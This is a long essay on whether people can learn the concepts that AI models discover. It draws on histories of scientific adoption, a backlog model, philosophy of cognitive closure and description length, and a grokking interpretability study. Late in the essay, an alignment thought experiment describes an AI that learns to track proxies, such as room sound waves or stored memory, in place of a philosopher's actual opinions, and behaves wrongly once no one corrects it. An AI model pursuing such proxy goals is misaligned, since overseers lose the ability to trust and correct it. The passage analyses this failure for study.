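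David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's principle in 1978 on nineteenth-century British scientists' reactions to Darwin. They found only weak support for it, since age made little difference to who accepted evolution. Levin, Stephan and Walker returned to the question in 1995 and, according to the medical humanities journal Hektoen International, found no influence of age in the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, suggest that the older geologists had more secure jobs and so risked less by holding an unorthodox view.

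Scientists can also accept good arguments quickly. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier points out that plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in a dozen years, and that chemists accepted Lavoisier's mature theory within a few years. He adds that Darwin's colleagues accepted the core of his ideas soon after publication.

The Darwin case is less encouraging by the strict standard of absorption, which requires people to explain why an idea works. Biologists agreed that species evolve long before they agreed on the mechanism. According to Penny's *Charles Darwin as a scientist*, they did not accept the many processes of microevolution, the small changes within populations, as a necessary part of the mechanism until the "new synthesis" of evolution and genetics. That came in the 1930s and 1940s, some seventy years after Darwin's book.

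Some of the evidence supports Planck. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Teams that paired a young first author with a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually runs the laboratory, were also more likely to do so.

Sobchuk and Beheim think that studies disagree partly because some count only arrivals in a field and others only departures. They use an equation from evolutionary biology to separate both from changes of mind:

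R · Δφ = i(φ_I − φ) − e(φ_E − φ) + r · δ

Here φ is the average use of an idea in the community, and Δφ is its change from one period to the next. Newcomers arrive at rate i with average use φ_I, and people leave at rate e with average use φ_E. A share r stays and changes its use by δ on average. R is the size of the new community relative to the old one.

For example, in a field of 100 scientists, 20 use an idea. Ten non-users retire, ten newcomers who use it arrive, and nobody changes their mind. The newcomers contribute 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 and the retirements contribute 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the share of users rises from 20% to 30%. Hull's results suggest that the last term, r · δ, accounted for much of the spread of Darwin's ideas.

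Sobchuk and Beheim applied the equation to the topics of 23,162 works of fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover among authors explained more of the change in topics than individual authors switching topics did, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. This fits Planck's picture, but it is weak evidence about how scientists respond to an idea that works, because novelists do not have to write about what is true and no experiment can show that an old topic was wrong.

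### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, took Planck's remark almost literally. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, they picked out 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used software that groups papers by content, regardless of who cites or works with whom, to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been active. They then compared how the number of papers in these subfields changed after the scientist's death with how it changed in 31,142 similar subfields whose elite scientists were still alive.

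After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%, and this increase kept growing until it fully offset the decline within five years.

The newcomers' output of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while their output in the bottom quarter didn't rise. They worked on the subfield's main topics, but almost all of the growth came from papers that cited nothing from within the subfield.

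Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that star scientists block rivals by controlling grants and journals, since hardly any of the stars sat on the committees that review grants. They think outsiders stay away because they don't want to challenge a leading figure, though close collaborators who outlive the star can sometimes keep newcomers out.

If they are right, the delay had little to do with how difficult the new ideas were. The outsiders were presumably just as able before the star died, and many could probably have contributed earlier. A field can thus be slow to adopt a new idea because of career incentives, even when its members are quite able to learn it.

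Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics or particle physics. They also distinguish revolutions, which scientists can't safely ignore for long, from ordinary advances, which allow more rivalry. Most machine-learned concepts will probably be small, such as a better chess plan or a new regularity in protein shapes, so this study may be a better guide to their adoption than the reception of Darwin.

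### Personal contact and longer training

The comparison of historical cases suggested that the lack of a compact statement of an idea is a serious obstacle to its adoption, but having one may not be enough, as the history of Feynman diagrams shows. Richard Feynman introduced these line drawings in 1948 to keep track of long calculations about interacting particles. Physicists could read the rules in journals, but the historian David Kaiser found that the diagrams spread mainly through personal contact. Freeman Dyson taught them to young researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who then taught them to colleagues and students at their next jobs.

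The adoption of biomedical ideas also depends on who knows whom. *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative* used text and network analysis to follow new ideas through the profession. Young innovators' ideas were adopted most among researchers close to each other in the network. At greater distances, mid-career innovators' ideas had the highest adoption.

A scientist's colleagues and former students can help spread a new idea. A model has neither, so somebody has to learn the concept from the machine and then teach it to others. The number of people who can do that limits how fast the concept spreads. A good AI tutor might remove this limit.

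The economist Benjamin Jones studied a different limit, which he called the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. He found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their famous work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Nintil's *Age and science* notes that Newton was 23 in his most celebrated year and Einstein was 26 in his.

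Researchers can respond by specialising and working in teams, so the field knows more while each member knows a smaller part of it. Explaining new ideas well in familiar terms also makes them quicker to learn. But Jones's numbers suggest that these measures haven't kept pace with the growing amount there is to learn, even when only people were adding to it.

### Crowded fields

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans argued that, past a certain point, publishing more papers slows a field's progress. They analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014, comparing years when a field published few papers with years when it published many.

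| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 13% |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% by citations | 9 years | under 1 year |

In a large field, the ranking of the most-cited papers barely changes, and few new papers are disruptive, meaning that later papers tend to cite them without also citing the work they built on. Some of the stability in the ranking may be arithmetic, since large citation counts vary less from year to year than small ones.

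The last row covers only papers that reached the top of their field, so it doesn't show that new ideas in general are adopted quickly. A new paper's chance of reaching the top falls as the field grows, and the few that succeed in a large field do so almost at once. Chu and Evans think this speed is a bad sign, because it means that a good idea no longer gains readers gradually as scientists find it in the references of other papers.

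Chu and Evans propose two ways that publishing too many papers at once can keep new ideas from spreading. First, overloaded readers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so an idea that fits nothing familiar goes unread. Second, new ideas interfere with each other, which Chu and Evans compare to grains falling on a pile of sand. When the grains fall one at a time, a single grain can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall too fast, they cause many small slides that disrupt each other before any gets far.

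The data fit this account but don't prove it. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, consider the possibility that a young field tries many directions and settles on a productive one, and that this settled canon then helps cause the field's growth. They still find an effect of field size after allowing for the passage of time, but they can't rule out other causes.

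Citations are also an imperfect measure of what a field has learned. The most-cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, but Chu and Evans themselves point out that nobody would call the field stagnant over that period.

Even with these doubts, their study is the most worrying one for machine-learned concepts. If readers' attention is the bottleneck, people could learn fewer concepts when a thousand arrive at once than when new ones arrive slowly. So even if people can learn any single concept given time, they might not be able to learn a thousand by repeating the process.

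### A simple backlog model

Suppose that *a* useful new concepts arrive each year and a community can absorb *b* of them. If *a* is larger than *b*, the backlog after *t* years is

B(t) = (a − b) · t

Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a real model, so these numbers are only an illustration. With *a* = 500 and *b* = 50, the backlog grows by 450 a year and reaches 4,500 after ten years. If people take the concepts in order of arrival, a concept that arrives then waits 90 years. Doubling the rate of learning to 100 still leaves the backlog growing by 400 a year. A single release can also raise *a* suddenly, as OpenAI's publication of hundreds of machine-written proofs did for mathematics in 2026.

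But nobody has to learn concepts in order of arrival. People can choose the most important ones, and importance is usually very uneven. Suppose that the second most important concept is worth half as much as the first, the third is worth a third as much, and so on. A community that absorbs the top 50 out of 500 then captures

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/500) ≈ 4.50 / 6.79 ≈ 66%

of the total value, although it has learned only 10% of the concepts. The benefit depends on choosing well:

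| Concepts arriving per year | Growth of backlog per year | Value captured, random choice | Value captured, half the choices from the true top 50 | Value captured, perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 10% | 35% | 66% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 1% | 25% | 49% |

When ten times as many concepts arrive, the backlog grows eleven times as fast, but a community that chooses perfectly which ones to learn still captures about half the value. The size of the backlog is a poor measure of the problem because it can grow while people still learn most of what matters.

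The model leaves out at least two things. It treats *b* as fixed, although Chu and Evans's results suggest that it may fall as *a* rises. It also adds up the values of separate concepts, but a concept may be useless without others that nobody has learned yet. Even 66% may not be enough for microscope AI, because a competitor who lets the AI act gets the benefit of everything it has learned.

### Whether people can recognise the important ideas

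Choosing well requires recognising a good concept before learning it thoroughly. Introducing *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 podcast conversation with the mathematician, Patel argued that this recognition can take decades or longer. His example was Copernicus's theory, which put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits. According to Patel, it at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older, Earth-centred theory.

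Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* describes how the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe compared Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories with observations. Ptolemy's was more accurate for Venus and Saturn, and Copernicus's for Mars and Jupiter. An astronomer who judged by accuracy alone had no clear reason to prefer either.

Physics Today's *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model* explains that Copernicus created a problem for himself by giving up a device that had made Ptolemy's orbits behave rather like ellipses, and he had to add extra small circles to compensate. He also asked readers to abandon the existing physics, which, as Physics Today's *The Copernican myths* points out, explained why things fall, why the Earth is round and why it stays still.

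Astronomers were slow to accept that the planets go round the Sun because the evidence was weak, and they were reasonable to hesitate. The idea itself is easy to picture. The decades from Copernicus to general acceptance therefore don't measure how long people need to learn a strange concept.

Tao's own account in the conversation is about how long it took to find better evidence. Johannes Kepler began with a beautiful theory that fitted the five regular solids, such as the cube, between the planets' spheres. Brahe's data, ten times more precise than any before, showed that the theory was off by about 10%. Kepler worked for years before he found that the orbits are ellipses, and he needed another ten years to find his third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from the Sun. He couldn't explain his laws, and it was a century before Newton did.

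Machine-learned concepts have an advantage over Copernicus's theory, because people can test a model's predictions before they understand it. That advantage may disappear when someone extracts a concept and states it in a form that people can use. The simplified version will often predict less accurately than the whole model, and readers may then keep using the model, just as many astronomers stayed with whatever gave better numbers.

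Tao expects this kind of checking to become the main constraint. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he compares AI's effect on ideas with the internet's effect on communication. People can now generate thousands of theories for one scientific problem, but they still have to verify and evaluate them. In the backlog model, *a* has become very easy to increase, while the quality of selection still depends on scarce human judgement.

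*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined how willing scientists were to adopt research ideas generated by AI. They preferred ideas that resembled their own work, and senior scientists were willing to adopt fewer ideas. Novelty and feasibility had smaller effects. If people choose among machine-learned concepts in the same way, they will mostly pick the ones closest to what they already know, which may be the least valuable ones to learn. However, the scientists were only stating their intentions, and turning down an idea in a survey has no consequences. They might choose differently if a strange concept had already outperformed their own methods.

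### Human training and model turnover

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported in 2026 that the median model stays at the top of its ranking for about seven weeks. If every model lasted that long, the top model would change about 37 times during a five-year doctorate, about 67 times in the nine years that a successful paper in a small field typically takes to reach the top of its citation ranking, and more than 220 times in a 30-year career. Planck thought that new scientific truths had to wait for a new generation of scientists. If learning from models also had to wait that long, people would never catch up.

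This comparison makes the problem look worse than it probably is. A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one and use mostly the same concepts. The old model's concepts also still work after another model takes the lead. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' 2023 study were still learning from AlphaZero about six years after DeepMind introduced it. How hard it is for people to keep up depends on how many new concepts each model adds, which a ranking of test scores doesn't measure.

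## Theoretical arguments about concepts too complex for people

In the backlog model, people can learn any single concept if they spend enough time on it. Some theorists doubt this, but they may be making different claims. A concept could be impossible for people to learn, however long they study it. It could be learnable but impossible to state briefly. Or it could have a short statement but still take more effort to learn than anyone can spare. Past conceptual revolutions are relevant to each claim in a different way.

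### Whether some concepts are closed to people

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't understand what an electron is. That doesn't make electrons any less real or natural, and a theory that people could never grasp might be just as ordinary to another kind of mind.

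McGinn's main example is the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He argues that we can't find it through introspection or by observing the brain. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Observing the brain shows us things laid out in space, and he thinks no arrangement in space could make the link intelligible. Scientists do infer things they can't see, such as molecules, but they introduce only what they need to explain their observations, and he argues that explaining physical observations of a brain never requires consciousness. In his view, a big increase in intelligence wouldn't help if the smarter mind formed its concepts in the same way.

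Even if McGinn's argument is right about consciousness, it doesn't carry over easily to machine-learned concepts, because it depends on a gap between what we know by introspection and what we know by perception. There is no such gap with a model that predicts protein shapes, since people can measure its inputs and outputs, and every step in between is arithmetic. McGinn also accepts that mathematical concepts don't seem tied to either perception or introspection, and he suggests that the more arcane parts of quantum theory may lie just within human limits. His position gives some reason to expect a limit on human understanding, but no particular reason to expect machine-learned concepts to fall beyond it.

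In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) uses the theory of computation to argue that no concept is too complex for people. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that all thinking is computation and that human brains are universal computers. He concludes that people can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can remove those limits.

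The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggests that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length, disputes this. Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper did for centuries. If people lack something else, he argues, Rees's claim amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he compares to belief in the supernatural.

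The first half of the dilemma confuses carrying out a computation with understanding it. Suppose a network needs a billion multiplications for one prediction. A person who did one multiplication a second, day and night, would finish in about 32 years. They would have the right answer but might have no idea why it was right. A calculator would speed up the work without helping them understand it. A reader in the discussion makes the same point with John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone answers messages in Chinese by following instructions, without understanding the messages. According to this reader, Einstein's pencil was different because the important results went back into his head, where he could reason further with them.

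The second half of the dilemma doesn't answer McGinn, since a theory that only other minds could grasp would still explain the world. Deutsch would probably reply that people, unlike chimpanzees, are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that anyone can explain. He thinks humans acquired this ability in a single jump, but admits that there is little explanation of how. Another reader points out that the claim that people are universal explainers is hard to test, because a counterexample would have to be an explanation that no human could think of.

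Deutsch's argument is also limited to comparing people with a future AI that can explain things. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations, and in 2019 he didn't believe that any existing AI could think. A distinction inside a trained network may help with prediction without explaining anything.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, take a more moderate position. They separate having an accurate theory of something, which they call representational access, from grasping that theory intuitively, which they call imaginative understanding. One of their examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Nobody can picture one as they picture a cube, but it's easy to work out how many edges it has. To go up a dimension, take two copies of the shape and join each corner to its twin. A cube has 12 edges and 8 corners, so a tesseract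 has

2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

Mathematicians have absorbed the concept, then, even though they can't imagine the object.

Boudry and colleagues use the same distinction against McGinn, who argues partly from how baffling the mind-body problem feels. Quantum theory is baffling too. If people are closed to it, closure is compatible with an extremely accurate theory, and if they aren't, bafflement is poor evidence of closure. Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago and report that human brains, adapted to slow, medium-sized objects, will never understand curved space or wave functions. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since.

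They infer from such cases that theories that once seemed incomprehensible may gradually become more intuitive, and they call this an "optimistic meta-induction." This is close to the optimistic inference, but it starts from theories that people have already written down, and a trained model doesn't provide one for people to get used to.

Boudry and colleagues also think pessimists have to show that no combination of tools, notations and collaborators could ever help. That seems fair if the pessimists claim that people can never learn a concept. But when someone proposes microscope AI as a safety plan, the optimist has the burden of proof, because a lack of proof that people will never learn a concept is no reason to expect them to learn it in time.

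The historical precedent holds up fairly well on the question of cognitive closure, because it shows that strangeness is a bad guide to what people can learn. But Rees is also worried about complexity. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite*, he suggests that people may first reach their limits with very complex systems, such as their own brains. The three historical revolutions provide little evidence about that, because the central ideas of each could be stated briefly.

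### Description length

One way to measure complexity is description length, the number of yes/no answers, or bits, needed to pick out a concept from the alternatives. Suppose that mushrooms have 20 yes/no properties, such as whether the cap is red, and that a mushroom is edible exactly when three particular properties all hold. The number of ways to choose 3 properties out of 20 is

(20 × 19 × 18) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140

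and log₂ 1,140 ≈ 10.2, so about 10 bits are enough to say which rule is correct.

If the rule has no pattern at all, its description has to give a separate answer for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of the 20 properties. At one bit per answer, the description would fill about 350 pages with 3,000 digits on each. No one could absorb such a rule. A person might look up answers in those pages, but there would be nothing to explain.

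| Kind of rule | Rules of this kind | Bits to pick one |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen property must hold | 20 | 4.3 |
| Three chosen properties must hold | 1,140 | 10.2 |
| Ten chosen properties must hold | 184,756 | 17.5 |
| At least a certain number of properties, from 1 to 20, must hold | 20 | 4.3 |
| Any rule whatever | 2 to the power 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The short descriptions work only for a reader who already knows what kind of rule to expect and has words for the properties. For example, anyone who can count immediately understands the rule that at least 11 of the 20 properties must hold. Someone who can't count would have to list every group of 11 properties that is enough, and there are 167,960 of them. A concept's description can therefore look hopelessly long just because the reader lacks one idea, in this case counting.

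New vocabulary doesn't make a patternless rule easier to learn, though. There are far fewer short descriptions than there are rules, so in any language, describing almost any rule takes nearly the full million bits. A language could give one of these rules a short name, but the reader would then have to learn the whole rule as the name's definition.

### Why a trained network isn't an arbitrary rule

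A network's behaviour can't be patternless, because the network is a short description of it. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so a table with an answer for each picture couldn't exist. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits, which is enormous for a reader but negligible compared with the table.

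Successful prediction is further evidence of a pattern. If the rule had no pattern, someone who learned the answers for a million of the 1,048,576 mushrooms could still only guess the other 48,576. A network that does well on cases unlike any in its training data must have learned some regularity that those cases share with the training data.

But the regularity may still be too long for a person to grasp. There is a huge range between 10 bits and 16 billion. The size of the whole file also overstates the length of any one concept in it, since a network may use many concepts and store them wastefully. No general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object, so a researcher who fails to find a short statement of what AlphaFold has learned can't conclude that none exists.

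Quantum theory, geometry and least squares show that some powerful ideas have a short core, but we can't infer from them how many useful ideas are long. Only people searched for the concepts we have now, and people look for short ideas. Before computers, nobody could have discovered or used a rule with a million exceptions.

### Human learning and logical length

Description length matters more here if it is related to how people learn. Feldman tested this connection with simple categories in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). His subjects saw pictures of "amoebas" that differed in two-valued features, such as the shape and size of the nucleus, and had to learn which ones belonged to a species. Each species corresponded to a logical rule, and Feldman measured the rule's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that expresses it with "and", "or"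 and "not".

Two made-up species show how this works. If the rule is "large", the formula mentions one feature. If the rule is that the nucleus must be either large or round but not both, the shortest formula is

(large and not round) or (round and not large)

which mentions features four times. Feldman tried a wide range of such rules, with three or four features and two to four members in each species, and found that length predicted difficulty well. People found the categories with longer formulas harder to learn.

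Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, extended the idea to categories that vary along two dimensions, including very irregular ones, and again found that description length accounted well for people's performance. This supports treating the lack of a compact statement as a real obstacle to learning.

The amoeba categories in the experiment are much simpler than the concepts in a large model. In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the experiment, Chater (2000) asked how far the result extends beyond simple logical categories. The subjects also had to discover each rule from examples, whereas students of quantum mechanics get the rule in a textbook, with reasons and exercises. A good explanation might make a fairly long rule easier to learn. The experiments show that longer rules are harder, but they can't establish the length at which people fail.

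The length of a rule also depends on the concepts people already have. Suppose that an amoeba belongs to the species when an odd number of its three features are present. The shortest formula using only "and", "or" and "not" mentions features ten times, but the word "odd" lets us state the rule in one short sentence. People who thought of it as a rule about odd numbers might find it much easier than the formula suggests.

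### Gödel's speed-up theorem

New concepts can shorten arguments even more dramatically. In 1936, the logician Kurt Gödel announced a result about the lengths of proofs. Take a formal system of arithmetic S and a suitably stronger system T. For any function f that a computer could calculate, some theorems have proofs in both systems but satisfy

length of shortest proof in S > f(length of shortest proof in T).

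If f(k) = 2ᵏ, for example, a theorem that takes 100 steps to prove in T takes more than 10³⁰ in S. Such theorems exist even if f grows much faster.

A sentence that talks about its own proofs gives the idea. Let A be the sentence

"S contains no proof of this sentence shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

Suppose S did contain such a short proof. Then A would be false, and S could show this by checking the proof. S would then prove both A and its opposite, which a consistent system can't do. So if S is consistent, A is true. S can also prove A by going through every possible proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and finding that none works, but this takes an absurdly long time. A stronger system that assumes the consistency of S can use the argument in this paragraph instead. Replacing 10¹⁰⁰ with a much larger number hardly lengthens the argument, as long as the number has a short definition.

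In Gödel's own version, the stronger system includes a higher kind of object, such as sets of numbers in addition to numbers. This is a reasonable model of what happens when mathematicians introduce a new concept. A proof that looks too long for anyone to follow may become short once people have the right concept.

However, the theorem is about the length of proofs, which mattered less in the historical comparison than having a compact statement. Sentence A is equally short in both systems, and only its proof changes. The theorem also gives no method for finding the helpful concept, and sentences like A are artificial. It can't show that the long machine-written proofs of 2026 have short versions.

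To accept a shorter proof, readers must also accept the stronger assumptions behind it. Lobachevsky's readers could follow his proofs but doubted his starting point. If an AI system used a powerful new concept to shorten a proof, mathematicians might have to choose between a short argument they don't yet trust and a long one they can't read.

Gödel's result mildly supports the optimistic inference. Born could write quantum theory's core in one line because mathematicians already had matrices, whereas someone in 1700 would have needed a much longer explanation. The present length of an idea or a proof is therefore weak evidence about its future length. But new vocabulary also has to be defined, and a term that takes 1,000 bits to define and saves 100 bits per use must be used ten times to make up for the length of its definition. Matrices easily exceed that because physicists and engineers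 use them everywhere, but a term for one odd feature of one model may never be used enough.

### Epistemic opacity and the cost of learning

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in his work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. Humphreys calls the process essentially opaque if people, by their nature, could never know all those steps. The network that takes 32 years to calculate by hand is opaque in this way because nobody can survey all of its multiplications, even though each one is easy.

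Whether a process is opaque can change as people learn more, and it depends on which steps matter. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. A program can calculate the factorial of 5 by multiplying 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 in a loop, or by repeatedly applying the rule that n! = n × (n − 1)!. A scientist who needs the answer doesn't have to know which method the program uses. Sullivan thinks the trouble with scientific AI comes much less from the number of hidden steps than from "link uncertainty", which is doubt about whether the connections a model makes between inputs and outputs hold in the world.

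If Sullivan is right, people could learn a concept from a network without surveying the network. Kaiser and colleagues go further and propose leaving the network opaque but requiring it to produce a mathematical theory that people can read and test. People can learn Newton's laws without knowing how his brain worked, and Kaiser and colleagues point out that human scientists don't submit measurements of their brain activity with their papers.

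This is a good reply to the claim that large models are too big to learn from, but it is less helpful for microscope AI. If a model writes down a theory but uses something else to make its own predictions, people who learn the theory haven't learned the concept the model uses. They also lose part of the safety benefit, because they are again relying on the model's output. The theory would still be useful to science if it made accurate predictions.

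Kaiser and colleagues add that people accept a new concept only if it refers to or modifies concepts they already have. If someone invents a "barbarbar", people will ask what it is, and an answer such as "a mammal" connects it to a concept they know. Einstein's space-time built on existing ideas of space, time and geometry. The modern physicist in AD 500 would find no such ideas to build on.

Suppose that a machine-learned concept requires ten unfamiliar ideas, and that each idea, and the concept itself, takes a month to learn. A person would need 11 months to learn the concept. A second concept that depends on the same ten ideas would take only one more month, but one that depends on ten different unfamiliar ideas would take another 11. The total learning time therefore depends heavily on how many underlying ideas the concepts share, as well as on the number of concepts.

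Boudry and colleagues note that an idea people once struggled to understand can later help them understand something else. Rutherford, for example, explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, although people had once found it hard to accept that planets circle the Sun. Boudry and colleagues also describe how physicists gradually learn to guess the result of a quantum calculation before doing it. But they don't claim that this can go on forever at the same pace. If there is a limit, they expect each step to take more effort, rather than progress to stop abruptly.

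The precedent is weaker if complex concepts take people too long to learn than if some concepts are entirely beyond them, because the first problem is harder to rule out. Nobody has shown that there is an absolute limit on what people can understand, and people who predicted one have often been wrong. Slow learning is compatible with every past success, and it could still keep people from absorbing enough concepts in time.

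### Whether capable learners converge

Learning concepts from machines would take less effort if machines tended to form concepts that people already have or nearly have. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues for something like this with his natural abstraction hypothesis. He thinks the structure of the world leads a wide range of capable learners, including people and AI systems, to summarise it in roughly the same ways.

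A litre of air shows why. It contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity. Almost none of this detail affects anything far away. To predict how hard the air pushes on a piston, one needs little more than its temperature, its volume and the amount of gas. If X is the full state of the air, Y is what happens at a distance, and f(X) is the summary, then approximately

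P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Someone who knows the summary f(X) can predict Y as well as someone who knows where every molecule is. Any learner with limited memory therefore has a reason to keep f(X) and throw the rest away. Whether real networks do this has to be measured.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons to doubt that learners generally converge on the same concepts. There may be many good ways to divide up the world, and people may have chosen theirs to suit human needs. More advanced concepts may also be more useful, or closer to how the world really is. Learners also invent some concepts for a special purpose, such as the concept of a pawn, which nothing in nature would suggest to someone who wasn't already playing chess. But the essay also notes that new concepts take computing power to develop and use, so a system may do better with a familiar one. For example, classical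 mechanics is accurate enough for a cannonball, so a quantum calculation would waste computing power.

The historical precedent doesn't necessarily fail if learners don't converge, because people often learn ideas they would never have found by themselves. Few students, for example, would have invented quantum mechanics. A lack of convergence means people are unlikely to reach a concept alone, and it may mean they need more intermediate steps, but it doesn't mean they can't learn the concept from someone who has it.

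Full convergence would also be a problem for microscope AI, because people could learn nothing new from a model that contained only concepts they already had. The proposal works best if models reach natural concepts before people do. The precedent is strongest in that case, because the same features of the world that led the model to a concept would help people recognise and check it.

One thought experiment from debates about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, involves an AI with practically unlimited computing power. The AI represents the world only in terms of quantum field theory, the physics of the fields that make up particles. Developers train it to predict the next word in a philosopher's books. It simulates the philosopher, the room and the page down to the last particle and reads off the next word, without ever needing the concept of a person,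 a belief or an argument.

The worry for alignment is what such a system would do when nobody is there to correct it. If the developers want it to act in ways the philosopher would approve of, it might instead learn in training to track the sound waves in one part of the room, or the memory of the computer that stored the books, because these matched the philosopher's opinions. Once the philosopher leaves, the sound waves and the computer's memory no longer match those opinions. Critics reply that developers test their models on data held back from training, but these data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they may contain the same accidental matches.

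Another objection is that no ordinary computer could run the simulation. Describing just 300 particles with two possible states each can take 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real systems have to summarise, which gives some support to Wentworth's hypothesis.

The thought experiment still complicates the optimistic inference. The AI's only concept is quantum field theory, which physicists already know. Its core equations fit on a page, and people can derive and teach them. But a physicist who understood everything in the model still couldn't predict the philosopher's next word, because the model's success comes from the amount of calculation it does.

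This adds a seventh difference to the earlier list, namely how much calculation a person needs to use the idea. Schrödinger's equation spread quickly because physicists could solve it for hydrogen with pencil and paper. A machine-learned concept could be stated compactly and still fail the test that Krenn and colleagues adopted, because nobody could see its consequences without exact calculation.

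Real models probably fall between Wentworth's litre of air and the quantum simulation. They have to summarise, but they can use far more numbers at once than a person can. One temperature is often enough to describe the air in a closed room, but a weather model may need one for each of a million places. A forecaster understands each of those numbers, since the concept of temperature is the same, but can't combine a million of them without a computer.

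## Measurements inside models: the size, number and form of learned concepts

Researchers can't tell from theory whether a trained network's concepts can be stated compactly, or whether larger models have more concepts, so they have tried to find out by looking inside networks. Their clearest success is with a very small network.

### A network that learned a formula

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

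It soon got every training sum right, but it did badly on the rest. Only after about 10,000 rounds of training did its accuracy on unseen sums climb to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. To find out what had changed, Nanda and colleagues took the network apart and found a formula in its 200,000 or so parameters. The score that the network gives to a possible answer c is approximately

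score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and αₖ is a fixed weight. Each cosine is a wave that repeats k times around the clock. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every wave is at its peak. For a wrong answer, only some of the waves are near their peaks, so the total is lower.

For 100 + 50, with every weight set to 1 for simplicity, the correct answer and two wrong ones get these scores:

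| k | c = 37 (correct) | c = 38 | c = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The last column shows that with k = 14 alone, 45 would score almost as well as 37, so one wave isn't enough. The network gets the waves for a + b by storing a sine and a cosine for each number and combining them with trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

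The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output with the formula's, the error on unseen sums fell. Deleting the five key frequencies lowered the network's accuracy to chance, while deleting all the others improved it slightly.

In this case, a large file of numbers can be stated as a compact formula. Anyone who knows trigonometry can use the formula, explain why it works and teach it to others, so people can learn this concept from the machine.

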